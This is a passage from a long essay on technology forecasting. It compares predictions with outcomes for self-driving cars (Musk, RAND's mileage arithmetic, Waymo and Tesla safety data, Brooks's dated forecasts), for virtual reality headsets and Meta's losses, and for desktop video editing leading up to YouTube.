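The forecasts in the top and bottom rows were made eleven years apart, and the promised year moved by ten. A forecast that is always about a year away gives almost no information about the date. Someone who answered "not next year" every time would have been right every time, without knowing more than Musk did about when the cars would be ready.

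In his latest forecast, at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised self-driving would work everywhere. He was much more careful minutes later, when an investor asked about owning a Cybercab (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). Forecasts made with justified 99% confidence should be wrong about once in a hundred times. Musk's history does not justify that number, although Tesla now has a working driverless service, which it lacked when he made nearly all his earlier forecasts.

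Musk's longest-range forecast was among his better ones. In October 2014 he named 2023 as the year when someone could get into a car, fall asleep and wake up at the destination. Tesla first carried passengers without a safety monitor in January 2026, in Austin. It was two to three years late on a nine-year horizon, at the edge of the 30% margin, and only with a taxi service in one city. Musk's later forecasts were much worse, although he had much more evidence by then.

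### Why a good ride proves so little

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the way, all but about 50 miles, while they worked the pedals. Demonstrations mostly show common situations, and software could already handle those on American highways by then. A car without a driver must also handle rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, a mattress on the road, or a child running after a ball.

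In a 2017 interview, Elon Musk promised that drivers would be able to sleep in their cars within two years. He also said that a car that crashed one time in a thousand would not be good enough to sleep in.

A rough calculation suggests that a self-driving car that already seems excellent may still be years from matching human drivers on safety. About one person dies on American roads for every 92 million miles driven. Suppose that one in a hundred of the car's serious failures would kill somebody if no human stepped in. To match human drivers, it could then fail no more than about once in 920,000 miles. If it now fails once in 1,000 miles, its failures must become 920 times rarer, which would take nearly ten halvings, or about a decade at one halving a year. A passenger who rides for a few hundred miles will probably see nothing go wrong in the first year or the tenth, so a forecaster cannot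 judge from good rides how close the car is to matching human drivers.

Proving that a car is safe enough is harder still. In a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how many miles of test driving it would take. They started from the 2013 death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, or 32,719 deaths in total.

If the death rate per mile is *r*, the chance that a fleet drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*rn*). To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below *r*, a fleet must drive enough miles without a death that a fleet with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. So e^(−*rn*) must equal 0.05, which makes *rn* about 3. With *r* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, *n* = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles.

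A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles, according to Kalra and Paddock's report, as quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018). When Kalra and Paddock wrote the report, the developer with the most experience had logged about 1.3 million miles.

That is also the easiest version of the test. If one person dies, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43, a gap that chance could just about produce. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this larger estimate, and similar ones from Volvo and the self-driving supplier Mobileye, for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The paper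 proposes a method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes. Any method still needs a great many miles, because deaths are rare.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 7.14 million miles with no human driver by the end of October 2023, according to Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work at the company. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, according to Waymo's safety data page. The company was then adding about four million miles a week, so it passed RAND's 275 million in early July.

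The total does not settle RAND's question. RAND's simplest test requires no deaths, whoever was at fault, and people have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of vehicles waiting at a light. RAND's rate also covers every kind of American road, whereas Waymo mostly drives in cities. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars that drove many of those miles differ from today's.

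Researchers get an answer sooner if they count injuries, which are much more common than deaths. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone. That is about 20 times the national death rate, so by the same arithmetic researchers need only about 14 million miles. Waymo's rate for these crashes is 0.01, or 95% lower. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo's rate is 0.67 and the human rate is 3.77, so Waymo's is 82% lower.

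These percentages depend on the human baseline, which Waymo's researchers calculated by dividing the crashes police recorded in the cities where Waymo operates by the miles people drove there. They included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, and left out freeways. They raised the injury figure because, by a federal estimate, the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

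The weighting matters because the baseline differs so much between cities, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the overall baseline falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, but Waymo's advantage shrinks only from 82% to about 74%. The baseline also includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars, so a sober adult in a new car would be a tougher comparison. Even so, the gap for serious injuries is too large for any of these choices to account for, and Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on city streets.

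Waymo's crash rate has not improved steadily, though. Its injury rate was 0.41 per million miles in the 2023 study and is now 0.67. The rise may be chance, since the earlier figure rests on about three crashes, and Waymo now drives in more and different places. Its driverless miles, by contrast, rose 38-fold in 32 months, doubling about every six months. At four million miles a week, the next doubling would take about 16 months, so growth will slow unless Waymo adds many more cars.

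### Robotaxis at the end of 2026

Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week and operates in 15 large American cities. Lyft alone gives well over ten million rides a week with human drivers, so even Waymo is still small by the standard Zimmer set.

Freeways have been Waymo's main difficulty this year. It began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It stopped them nationwide after its cars entered construction zones in May 2026, and gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

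On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo then also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, though it continues to test there with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. We can't settle the dispute with the safety comparison, because its human baseline leaves out freeways.

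Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller but growing faster. Its cars carry passengers with no employee on board in eight metropolitan areas: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area it still uses safety drivers. In July 2025 Musk expected the service to reach half the American population by the end of that year. In July 2026, Reuters' *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) found that it operated in a handful of cities, often only in outlying areas.

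Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor by July 2026 and one million by early September. By late October the total had reached 3.3 million, doubling about once a month. Tesla announced ten million autonomous miles on 2 December, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total included supervised driving.

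Tesla's driverless service injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists from 22 January to 18 October 2026, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the shareholder meeting. At the human rate that Waymo uses for Austin, the service's 3.3 million miles would have led to about 11 injury crashes. Having none is good evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver, although human drivers would have fewer than 11 such crashes in the quieter suburbs where the cars mostly drive. The record is almost no evidence about deaths, since human drivers would kill somebody only about once in 28 stretches of 3.3 million miles.

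Chinese companies have followed a similar course. The search company Baidu said its Apollo Go service gave more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, about as many as Waymo had given that spring. Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller fleets in several Chinese cities, and WeRide has expanded to Abu Dhabi.

Driverless trucks are further behind. In October 2016 Otto, which Uber owned, sent a truckload of beer 120 miles down a Colorado freeway while the driver sat in the berth behind the cab. Regular driverless freight service on American highways began only in spring 2025, when Aurora, led by the former head of Google's car project, started hauling goods between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

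### A sceptic's dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own dated forecasts, most of them in the form "no earlier than", and he has scored them every year since. He expected no driverless taxi service in a major American city before 2021, even one with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day. He expected such services to reach ten major cities no earlier than 2025 and 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028.

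He also kept a chart of 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. He found that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true, even late.

Brooks's forecast about ten cities was right, since Waymo was in only five at the end of 2025. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the middle of 2026, he also declared his forecast about 50 cities correct, 18 months before its deadline. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and could not see it growing fivefold in 2027. Waymo reached 15 by October 2026. Fifty by the end of 2027 is still unlikely, but Waymo has grown faster than he expected.

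Brooks did worse on a taxi service in a major city that picks up and drops off passengers wherever they like, even within a limited area. He predicted this would come no earlier than 2032. At the start of 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years before his date. He still refuses to count this as a miss, because remote staff can help Waymo's cars when needed and he had meant cars that need no people at all.

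Critics can fairly object that Brooks reads his terms too strictly, since a passenger who gets into an empty car and arrives safely has used a driverless taxi. By an ordinary reading, he was at least as wrong as most of the optimists, in the other direction. The form of his forecasts also helps him, because a forecast of "no earlier than 2032" counts as correct even if the event never happens. Only one of his forecasts about driverless cars also gave a latest date. He expected some major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable district by 2031, and he now thinks that forecast is in grave danger of failing.

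He has a point about the remote staff. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They met more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and stationary Waymos blocked busy intersections. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 to close doors that passengers have left open. The number of people needed to support each car largely determines whether a robotaxi is cheaper than a taxi with a driver, so it matters a lot for forecasting adoption but much less for judging whether the car can drive.

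Brooks's newer forecasts show the same bias. In January 2026 he wrote that the success of self-driving cars in the American market would depend only on Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. By November Tesla had more robotaxis registered in Texas than Waymo did. Registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers, but Tesla has driverless cars in eight metropolitan areas, so it does have a service.

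### Capability, cost and permission

Companies have often blamed regulators for their delays. In June 2016 Musk called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" and said it was less than two years from completion. He expected regulators to take at least another year because they would want billions of miles of data. In July 2026, when analysts asked why the robotaxi rollout was slow, Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering said "Regulatory situations are different city by city", according to Reuters.

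Driverless cars were slow to appear even where the law allowed them, so regulation was not the main cause of delay. Texas has allowed cars without a human driver since 2017 and Florida since 2019. Tesla, which is based in Texas, first carried passengers there without a monitor in January 2026, more than eight years after it became legal, and reached Florida in July 2026. The technology caused these delays. It also caused Google to miss Brin's forecast and GM to miss its 2019 date, since neither company had a car that it could safely send out without a driver.

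Regulators sometimes allowed testing too soon. Arizona welcomed Uber's test cars in 2016 with very few rules. In March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, while the safety driver was looking away. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020.

In August 2023 California let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her along the road. The state withdrew Cruise's permit within weeks. Brooks writes that Cruise had not been fully open about what happened. GM ended the business in December 2024, saying that expanding it would take too much time and money.

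Cost explains more of the delay since about 2020. A company with a car that works in one city must still buy vehicles, fit them with sensors, map the streets, and pay for depots, cleaners and remote staff. Waymo had only about 1,500 cars in May 2025. By one estimate, 800 were in San Francisco that August, which was too few to meet demand, and Brooks usually waited longer there for a Waymo than for an Uber.

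Tesla has bet on cheaper vehicles that use cameras and software, without the laser sensors Waymo uses. It plans to sell the Cybercab for about $30,000 up front plus a monthly fee. The low cost should let Tesla grow faster once the software is good enough, and its recent doublings are consistent with that. But cheaper cars could not make the software good enough sooner, and Tesla's took longer than Waymo's to reach that point.

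Regulators mostly affect where the cars appear first. Tesla runs without safety drivers in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser, and with them in California. Nine European Union countries have approved its driving software, but only with a person supervising, so the arrival of unsupervised Teslas there depends partly on governments. New York has long required a human driver. Once the cars are plainly safe enough, these restrictions could become the main thing slowing adoption, and for Waymo on city streets that may already be the case.

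Waymo's cars were still driving into construction zones six months after the company had tried to fix the fault. California then ordered a restriction on its freeway rides, and Waymo also stopped them in Arizona, Florida and Texas, where the order had no force. Regulatory delay therefore doesn't fully explain the loss of freeway rides.

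## Virtual reality

A virtual reality (VR) headset holds a screen in front of each eye and redraws the picture as the wearer's head moves, so the wearer seems to be inside the scene. People don't need a licence to use one at home, and faulty headsets rarely hurt anyone. Regulators therefore had almost no effect on how VR spread, so it is a clearer test than self-driving cars of what happens when a technology improves and people are free to choose whether to use it.

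Forecasters have expected VR to become part of ordinary life twice, in the early 1990s and again from about 2012.

### The first wave

People foresaw VR as early as the 1950s, before they foresaw the internet, according to *Timing Technology*. VR became famous around 1990 through Jaron Lanier, whose company VPL Research sold headsets and sensor gloves to laboratories. Lanier hoped for "post-symbolic" communication, in which people would share an experience directly instead of describing it. The writer George Gilder expected Hollywood to turn to VR, but neither gave a date.

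Two video game makers gave dates for their VR products. In 1993 Sega showed a headset and promised to sell it for about $200 that autumn, but it never went on sale. In 1995 Nintendo released the Virtual Boy, a red-and-black 3D display on a stand, which it promoted as VR although the picture did not respond to head movements. Nintendo's president expected to sell three million in Japan by March 1996, but the company sold fewer than 800,000 worldwide and withdrew the product within a year.

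The kind of headset Sega promised eventually arrived at the promised price, but 25 years late. Facebook, which had bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014, announced the Oculus Go at $199 (Daily Sabah, 2017) and released it in 2018. The Go wasn't a hit either, and Facebook stopped selling it in 2020.

### The second wave

Oculus started the second wave in 2012 with a prototype called the Rift. Oculus's founder, Palmer Luckey, said that someone could have built the Rift in 2008 for about $500 if anybody had been paying attention. That date is probably too early, because the Rift relied on the cheap, sharp screens made for smartphones, which became good enough only around 2012.

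According to Lavenda's *My Prediction for Technology in 2020?*, the consultancy Frost & Sullivan forecast that "computer-simulated environments" would govern business, healthcare, education and even personal relationships in 2020. The pandemic that year strongly favoured this outcome, because people stuck at home worked, studied and saw doctors through a computer. But they did so by video call, on the screens they already had. Facebook's revenue from VR and related products in 2020 was $1.1 billion, about 1.3% of its total.

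The most detailed forecast came from the investment bank Goldman Sachs in January 2016. It covered VR and augmented reality (AR), which adds computer images to the wearer's view of the real world. In the bank's base case, companies would ship 125 million headsets a year by 2025, and the market would be worth $80 billion, $45 billion from hardware and $35 billion from software. In *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* (Goldman Sachs, 2016), the analyst Heather Bellini compared this to the market for desktop PCs. The bank also gave a fast case of $182 billion, in which headsets became general-purpose computers, and a slow case of $23 billion (Hamilton, 2016, *Nearly 6 Million Wired VR Headsets Could Ship in 2016, Analyst Says*).

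The market in 2025 was far smaller than the slow case. Meta (formerly Facebook) sold more VR headsets than anyone else, and its whole VR and AR division had revenue of $2.2 billion. Even if all of that had come from $300 headsets, Meta would have sold only about seven million. Analysts estimated that the whole industry sold fewer than ten million VR headsets a year in the mid-2020s, so the base case was more than twelve times too high. Under the 30% rule, Goldman Sachs's forecast has until late 2027 to come true, but sales are falling.

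The bank considered its forecast cautious because it assumed that adoption would be much slower than for smartphones or tablets. Hundreds of millions of people came to own those products, so stretching their growth curve over more years delays adoption but still assumes that a similar number of people will eventually own headsets.

Headset prices fell faster than Goldman Sachs had suggested, but adoption still fell far short of its forecast. The bank had suggested that prices might fall like those of earlier devices, which had dropped 5–7% a year for computers and smartphones and 13% for tablets. In 2016 the Rift cost $599 and needed a computer costing at least $500. In 2020 Facebook released the Quest 2, with a sharper picture and a built-in computer, for $299, so the total cost of a headset and computer had fallen by about 28% a year.

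The consultancy Deloitte was much less optimistic in 2016. It expected VR to have its first billion-dollar year, with about 2.5 million headsets sold and most of the spending by committed gamers. Companies shipped 6.3 million devices that year, according to figures from the research firm SuperData that Tracy reported in the Daily Dot, but most were cheap holders for a phone. Deloitte was forecasting only one year ahead, which is much easier than forecasting nine, but its description of the customers still fits a decade later.

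In October 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said, "We want to get a billion people in virtual reality." UploadVR noted that he had set no time limit and had not said whether those people would each need a headset, so nobody can judge whether the goal has been missed. In 2021, when he renamed the company Meta, he hoped that the "metaverse", a set of shared virtual worlds, would reach a billion people within a decade. This goal has a deadline, but it doesn't depend on virtual reality, because people can also enter such worlds on a phone.

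Companies shipped 2.3 million VR and AR headsets in the first quarter of 2017, according to TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Has an Ambitious Goal for Virtual Reality*. That is about nine million a year, so annual shipments have hardly grown since Zuckerberg set the goal, although many of the 2017 devices were phone holders. At seven million a year, it would take more than 140 years to get a billion headsets into use, even if none wore out.

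### What improved

Comfort depends most on the delay between a head movement and the matching change in the picture. If a wearer turns at 100 degrees a second and the picture lags by a tenth of a second, the scene is ten degrees out of place, about the width of a fist at arm's length. A delay that long makes many people feel sick within minutes. Developers usually aim for 20 milliseconds or less, which cuts the error to two degrees or less.

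Sharpness depends on how many pixels the headset shows for each degree of the wearer's view. A thumb at arm's length is about two degrees wide, so at 15 pixels per degree an image that wide has only 30 pixels across. The headset also needs to track the head's position, because one that tracks only rotation shows the wrong picture when the wearer leans or steps sideways.

The values for the 1990s are approximate, because headsets varied a lot.

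| | About 1991 (laboratory and arcade headsets) | 2013 (Oculus developer kit) | 2016 (Oculus Rift) | 2026 (Meta Quest 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 100 milliseconds or more | About 50 | About 20 | 20 or less |
| Pixels per degree | About 4 | About 6 | About 15 | About 25 |
| Tracking | Rotation and position, but slow | Rotation only | Rotation and position, with a sensor on the desk | Rotation, position and hands, with no outside sensor |
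| Weight | More than 1 kg | 380 g | 470 g | 515 g |
| Price | Tens of thousands of dollars with the computer | $300 plus a computer | $599 plus a computer | A few hundred dollars, computer included |

Delay and position tracking were good enough for comfort by 2016, and headsets had fallen to the price of a games console by 2020. The weight on the wearer's face has increased since 2013, because manufacturers moved the computer and the battery into the headset. That also made headsets cheaper and removed the cable.

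However short the delay, players can still get sick when they steer through a virtual world while standing still, because their eyes see movement that their bodies cannot feel. In *VR's Grand Challenge*, Michael Abrash, the chief scientist of Oculus, doubts that engineers will be able to simulate the sense of balance in the foreseeable future. Game designers avoid the problem by keeping players in one place or having them jump from spot to spot, which rules out many kinds of game.

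Abrash also made the most exact forecasts of the second wave. In October 2016 he described the headset of 2021, according to Road to VR's *Oculus Chief Scientist Predicts the Next 5 Years of VR Technology*. He was right that headsets would work without cables and track bare hands, and the Quest did both in 2019. He thought eye tracking was his riskiest prediction, and Meta first sold a headset with it in October 2022, about a year later than he forecast.

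His other predictions did worse. He expected 30 pixels per degree, twice the Rift's resolution, but apart from specialist equipment, no headset reached that until Apple's in 2024. He also expected headsets to get lighter, the field of view to widen from about 100 degrees to 140, and the lenses to adjust their focus for near and distant objects. No mass-market headset has the wider view or adjustable focus yet, so those two forecasts are at least five years late.

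In 2018 Abrash reviewed these forecasts and called them "pretty much on track", though about a year behind. Road to VR's *Oculus Chief Scientist Dives Deep Into the Near Future* reported that he thought he had been too cautious about displays, because a prototype called Half Dome already had the 140-degree view and the adjustable focus. Eight years later, the headsets people buy still have neither feature. Engineers can build one headset with a wide view much sooner than they can fit that view into a light, cheap product along with everything else, so a forecaster who relies on prototypes will predict the capability too early.

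Sharpness may also be further from its threshold than it looks. Abrash put the limit of good eyesight at around 120 pixels per degree. The Rift had 15 in 2016 and Meta's Quest 3 had 25 in 2023, a rate that doubles sharpness about every nine and a half years. At that pace, affordable headsets would match Abrash's limit in the mid-2040s. They would reach 60 pixels per degree, a more common estimate for normal eyesight, around 2035. Nobody knows how many people are waiting for either level of sharpness before they buy a headset.

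### What people did with their headsets

Meta (2022) was the first of the company's annual results to report its VR and AR division, Reality Labs, separately. Its figures, in billions of dollars, are a fair guide to demand because Meta dominates the market:

| Year | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| 2020 | 1.14 | 6.62 |
| 2021 | 2.27 | 10.19 |
| 2022 | 2.16 | 13.72 |
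| 2023 | 1.90 | 16.12 |
| 2024 | 2.15 | 17.73 |
| 2025 | 2.21 | 19.19 |

Reality Labs' revenue doubled in 2020 and again in 2021, when the $299 Quest 2 was new and many people were stuck at home. It has never returned to its 2021 level, although Meta released two better headsets and the division began to earn money from smart glasses. Over the seven years, Reality Labs lost $88 billion on revenue of $12 billion. Much of the spending went to research into AR and smart glasses, so VR accounts for only part of the loss.

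The losses also help explain why headsets kept improving. Meta paid for much of the progress because it expected a huge market, which had not appeared. A forecaster who extends the capability trend is therefore assuming that someone will keep paying for improvements, which depends partly on demand.

According to press reports in 2022, Meta's data showed that more than half of Quest headsets were out of use six months after purchase. Early in 2023 a Meta executive told staff the company had sold nearly 20 million Quests, but recent buyers were less enthusiastic than earlier ones. These reports are several years old, and Meta doesn't publish regular figures. The reports of falling use and enthusiasm still matter more than the sales figures, because price cannot explain why people stop using a headset they already own.

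Apple took the opposite approach to Meta. Its Vision Pro, released in February 2024 for $3,499, had a much sharper picture than the Quest and let the wearer control it by looking and pinching. It weighed more than 600 grams, even though Apple had moved the battery to a separate pack. Analysts estimated Apple sold fewer than half a million in the first year. In 2025 Apple reportedly set aside work on a lighter version to concentrate on smart glasses.

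Meta has now slowed down too. In July 2026 it still said it was building several new headsets (Hall 2026, *We're building multiple next-generation headsets*). By October Zuckerberg had told investors that Meta would "only ship new devices when we have major breakthroughs" (GamesRadar+, *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*). The division has also closed game studios this year, which will leave headset owners with less to play.

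Sales of Quest headsets fell in the third quarter of 2026, and Reality Labs lost $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). Meta expects the division to lose $18–19 billion over the whole year, which would bring its total losses since 2019 to about $106 billion.

Meta's smart glasses are selling better than its VR headsets. They look like ordinary spectacles and contain a camera, speakers and an AI assistant, and most have no display. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, said it sold more than seven million in 2025, about as many as the whole industry's VR headsets. These sales are a success for wearable computers, but they don't bear out the VR forecasts, because the glasses don't put the wearer in a virtual scene.

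### Too heavy, or not wanted

Optimists say demand is weak because headsets are not good enough yet. The Quest 3 weighs ten times as much as a pair of smart glasses, presses on the face and blurs small text. Sales did rise when the price fell, which suggests some people had been waiting. On this view, VR in 2026 resembles smartphones in 2004, and a light enough headset will sell to almost everyone.

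Sceptics think few people want VR however good it gets. A headset cuts wearers off from everyone else in the room and stops them cooking, minding a child or glancing at a phone. A sharper picture doesn't fix that and may make it worse. People can watch television or use a phone while doing other things, but most may want a fully enclosed experience only occasionally, like a roller coaster ride.

Sales figures fit both explanations. Annual sales of seven million headsets could come from the early days of a product that a billion people will eventually own, or from a mature product with 28 million regular users who replace their headsets every four years.

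The evidence on use is more informative but also ambiguous. Owners were giving up their headsets even as the hardware improved, which supports the sceptics. But the keenest people buy first, so later buyers would be less enthusiastic even if VR were on its way to a billion users. Software also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because studios make few games for a small audience, and the audience stays small partly because there are few games.

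An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could lend headsets to randomly chosen people, giving half of them a much lighter model with the same picture and software, and count how many in each group still used them after six months. If many more people kept using the lighter model, weight was a real obstacle. If both groups stopped using their headsets, making them lighter would not create a mass market, although some other shortcoming might be to blame.

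Meta's VR Glasses, due in spring 2027, will be a rough test of whether people keep using a headset if it is lighter. They weigh about 100 grams, a fifth as much as the Quest 3, because a cable connects them to a separate computer. They cost $1,299.99, so poor sales would be weak evidence about the effect of weight. A better measure is the share of buyers who still wear them every week a year later, compared with the share of Vision Pro owners, who also paid a lot for a sharp picture but got a heavy headset.

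For now, the sceptics have the stronger argument about headsets like today's, which have had ten years to catch on, with falling prices and a very large subsidy. Their case is weaker for VR in general, because no company has yet sold a light headset to a mass market.

The steady improvement of headsets cannot settle the debate over adoption, because both sides accept that headsets are improving. They disagree about how many people would use a headset that had no faults, which trends in resolution, weight and price do not show. A forecaster who misjudges the rate of improvement will get the timing of adoption wrong, but one who overestimates the eventual number of users can be right about every improvement and still predict a level of adoption that never happens.

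## Desktop video

Virtual reality headsets became cheap and good, but few people kept using them. Billions of people did turn out to want homemade video, but only after several things besides the equipment had changed.

In the late 1980s, "desktop video" meant using a personal computer to edit and mix video. Until then, editors had copied shots one after another from source tapes to a master tape, so to lengthen a shot in the middle, they had to recopy everything after it. A broadcaster's editing suite, with its tape machines, mixer and effects units, cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

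Computers took over this work in pieces. In 1990 NewTek released the Video Toaster, a card for Commodore's Amiga computer that switched between video sources and added titles and effects, but the picture still ran from one tape machine to another. Lightworks and Avid, two editing systems launched in 1989, copied the footage onto hard disks so that editors could rearrange shots in any order. The copies were too poor to broadcast, so technicians followed a list of the editor's cuts to assemble the programme from the original film or tape.

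### Reasoning from print

Forecasters were confident that video would follow the path of desktop publishing. After 1985, a small office with a Macintosh, a laser printer and page-layout software could produce a magazine without a typesetter, and thousands of small publishers appeared.

Malcolm Abrams and Harriet Bernstein made the comparison in their 1989 book *Future Stuff*, excerpted in Gizmodo's *6 Incredibly Accurate Predictions About TV From 1989*. They also thought video rental shops could be out of business by 2000, because people would order films by phone and a computer that doubled as a television would store them overnight.

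Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the most careful forecast. In *Building the open road*, Kapor (1991) expected a national network to reach nearly all American homes "by the end of the next decade", which probably means 2010, since he used "this decade" for the 1990s. He thought video on demand would then open "floodgates to vast new amounts of independent work" because editing equipment was getting so cheap. Customers would watch two-minute samples of homemade videos, then order the full programme and save it on blank tape. He expected large and small producers to coexist as they do in book publishing, where some firms are run from a kitchen table.

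Kapor added two qualifications, according to Elon University's database of predictions. He expected mass-market entertainment to stay in great demand, and he wanted the law to guarantee small producers access to the cables that carried everyone else's programmes.

George Gilder went much further in *Life After Television* (1994), which the publisher describes as foretelling "certain death" for traditional television. He wrote that the film business made about a hundred movies a year while American publishers issued some 55,000 new hardcover titles, and he predicted that video would come to resemble books. Elon University quotes his prediction that in the next decade "thousands of screenwriters will be able to make and distribute ...". In a magazine article the same year, Gilder wrote that 50,000 screenwriters were queuing at the "Hollywood bottleneck" and would soon reach audiences around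 the world by appealing to special interests.

John Warnock, a co-founder of Adobe, which made the editing program Premiere, told Wired in 1994 that the same thing would happen to video as had happened to print design once the tools got cheaper. He gave no date but, according to Elon University's entry, said the change would be slow because far fewer designers could work with video than with print. By 1999 he sounded less enthusiastic about video on the web, complaining in the Los Angeles Times' *Pioneer Paints Portrait of Graphics’ Future* that video, like voicemail, "locks you into a linear sequence".

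### The tools get cheap

The tools improved roughly as these forecasters expected, though from a low level. Microsoft released Video for Windows in late 1992, and many pundits predicted a revolution. A year later most computer users were unaware of it, according to English's computer magazine column *Fast forward*. The picture measured 160 by 120 pixels, about the size of a stamp, and a 30-second clip took up 4 megabytes.

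Full-screen video at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second needs 32 times as much data as video at 160 by 120 pixels and 15 frames a second. With the same compression, an hour of full-screen video would fill about 15 gigabytes. ProVideo Coalition, a site for video professionals, describes a production company that was quoted $18,000 in 1995 for 18 gigabytes of disks for its editing system. At that price, storing one hour would have cost about $15,000. By about 2013, when a 2-terabyte portable drive cost less than $100, storing the same hour cost less than a dollar. The 1995 disks were a special fast type, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall in price.

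The prices of whole systems fell almost as dramatically. The first two prices and the last are approximate.

| Date | Equipment | Price |
|---|---|---|
| About 1990 | Broadcast editing suite | Several hundred thousand dollars |
| About 1991 | Video Toaster with an Amiga, but no tape machines | $5,000 |
| 1999 | Digital camera and home editing system | $10,000, of which the camera was at least $4,000 |
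| 2008 | Camera that shoots professional-quality high-definition video | $2,000 |
| 2026 | Phone that shoots and edits video sharper than high definition | A few hundred dollars |

Film editors were among the first professionals to switch to digital editing, because they needed only a rough picture to choose their shots. To attract them, Lightworks copied the lever on the Steenbeck, the machine most of them used to cut film, and supplied a manual that explained what a mouse was. In 1997 *The English Patient*, which Walter Murch edited on an Avid, became the first digitally edited film to win the Oscar for editing.

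Finishing a programme on the computer took longer to become practical, because the picture had to be good enough to broadcast. Desktop systems reached that standard between about 1996 and 1998, according to ProVideo Coalition's history of the early systems. In those years the picture from the Media 100, a cheaper rival to the Avid, improved from roughly home-videotape quality to broadcast quality. By 2002, *The Future of Digital Post* in TV Technology described desktop editing as a mature technology.

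Professionals changed over in about a decade, and the change reorganised their industry. Eight companies worked on one high-end television commercial in 1997, and two worked on a comparable one in 2013. But the United States has more film and video editors today than it had when the makers of the Media 100 ran an advertising campaign with the slogan "kill the editor", which suggested that a secretary could do the job.

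### What was still missing

Gilder's screenwriters had their equipment by late 1999. LA Weekly reported that a well-equipped home suite cost about $10,000 and that Apple was giving away a simple editing program, iMovie, with its new computers. *The Blair Witch Project* had cost $40,000 and grossed over $140 million. But of the more than 1,000 independent films made the year before, fewer than a dozen had found a company to put them in cinemas. Showing them over the internet was "still a pipe dream".

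Amateurs needed several things besides cheap cameras and editing software to reach an audience. Storage was the easiest to get. An hour of digital camcorder footage takes about 13 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer could hold by about 2000.

Home internet connections took several more years to become fast enough. A three-minute clip at 300 kilobits a second, roughly the rate of early web video, is 54 megabits. It takes 18 minutes to download over a dial-up modem at 50 kilobits a second, but 36 seconds over a broadband line at 1.5 megabits a second, so a broadband viewer can watch the clip while it downloads. About 3% of American adults had broadband at home in 2000, about a third in 2005 and more than half in 2008.

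Hosting was a problem because the bill rose with the number of views. A million viewings of that three-minute clip come to 6,750 gigabytes. If a hosting company charged $3 a gigabyte, the maker of a popular clip would owe about $20,000 and earn nothing from it. Three former PayPal employees founded YouTube in February 2005, and it solved this problem by hosting everybody's videos for free. Google bought it in October 2006 for $1.65 billion and could afford the losses.

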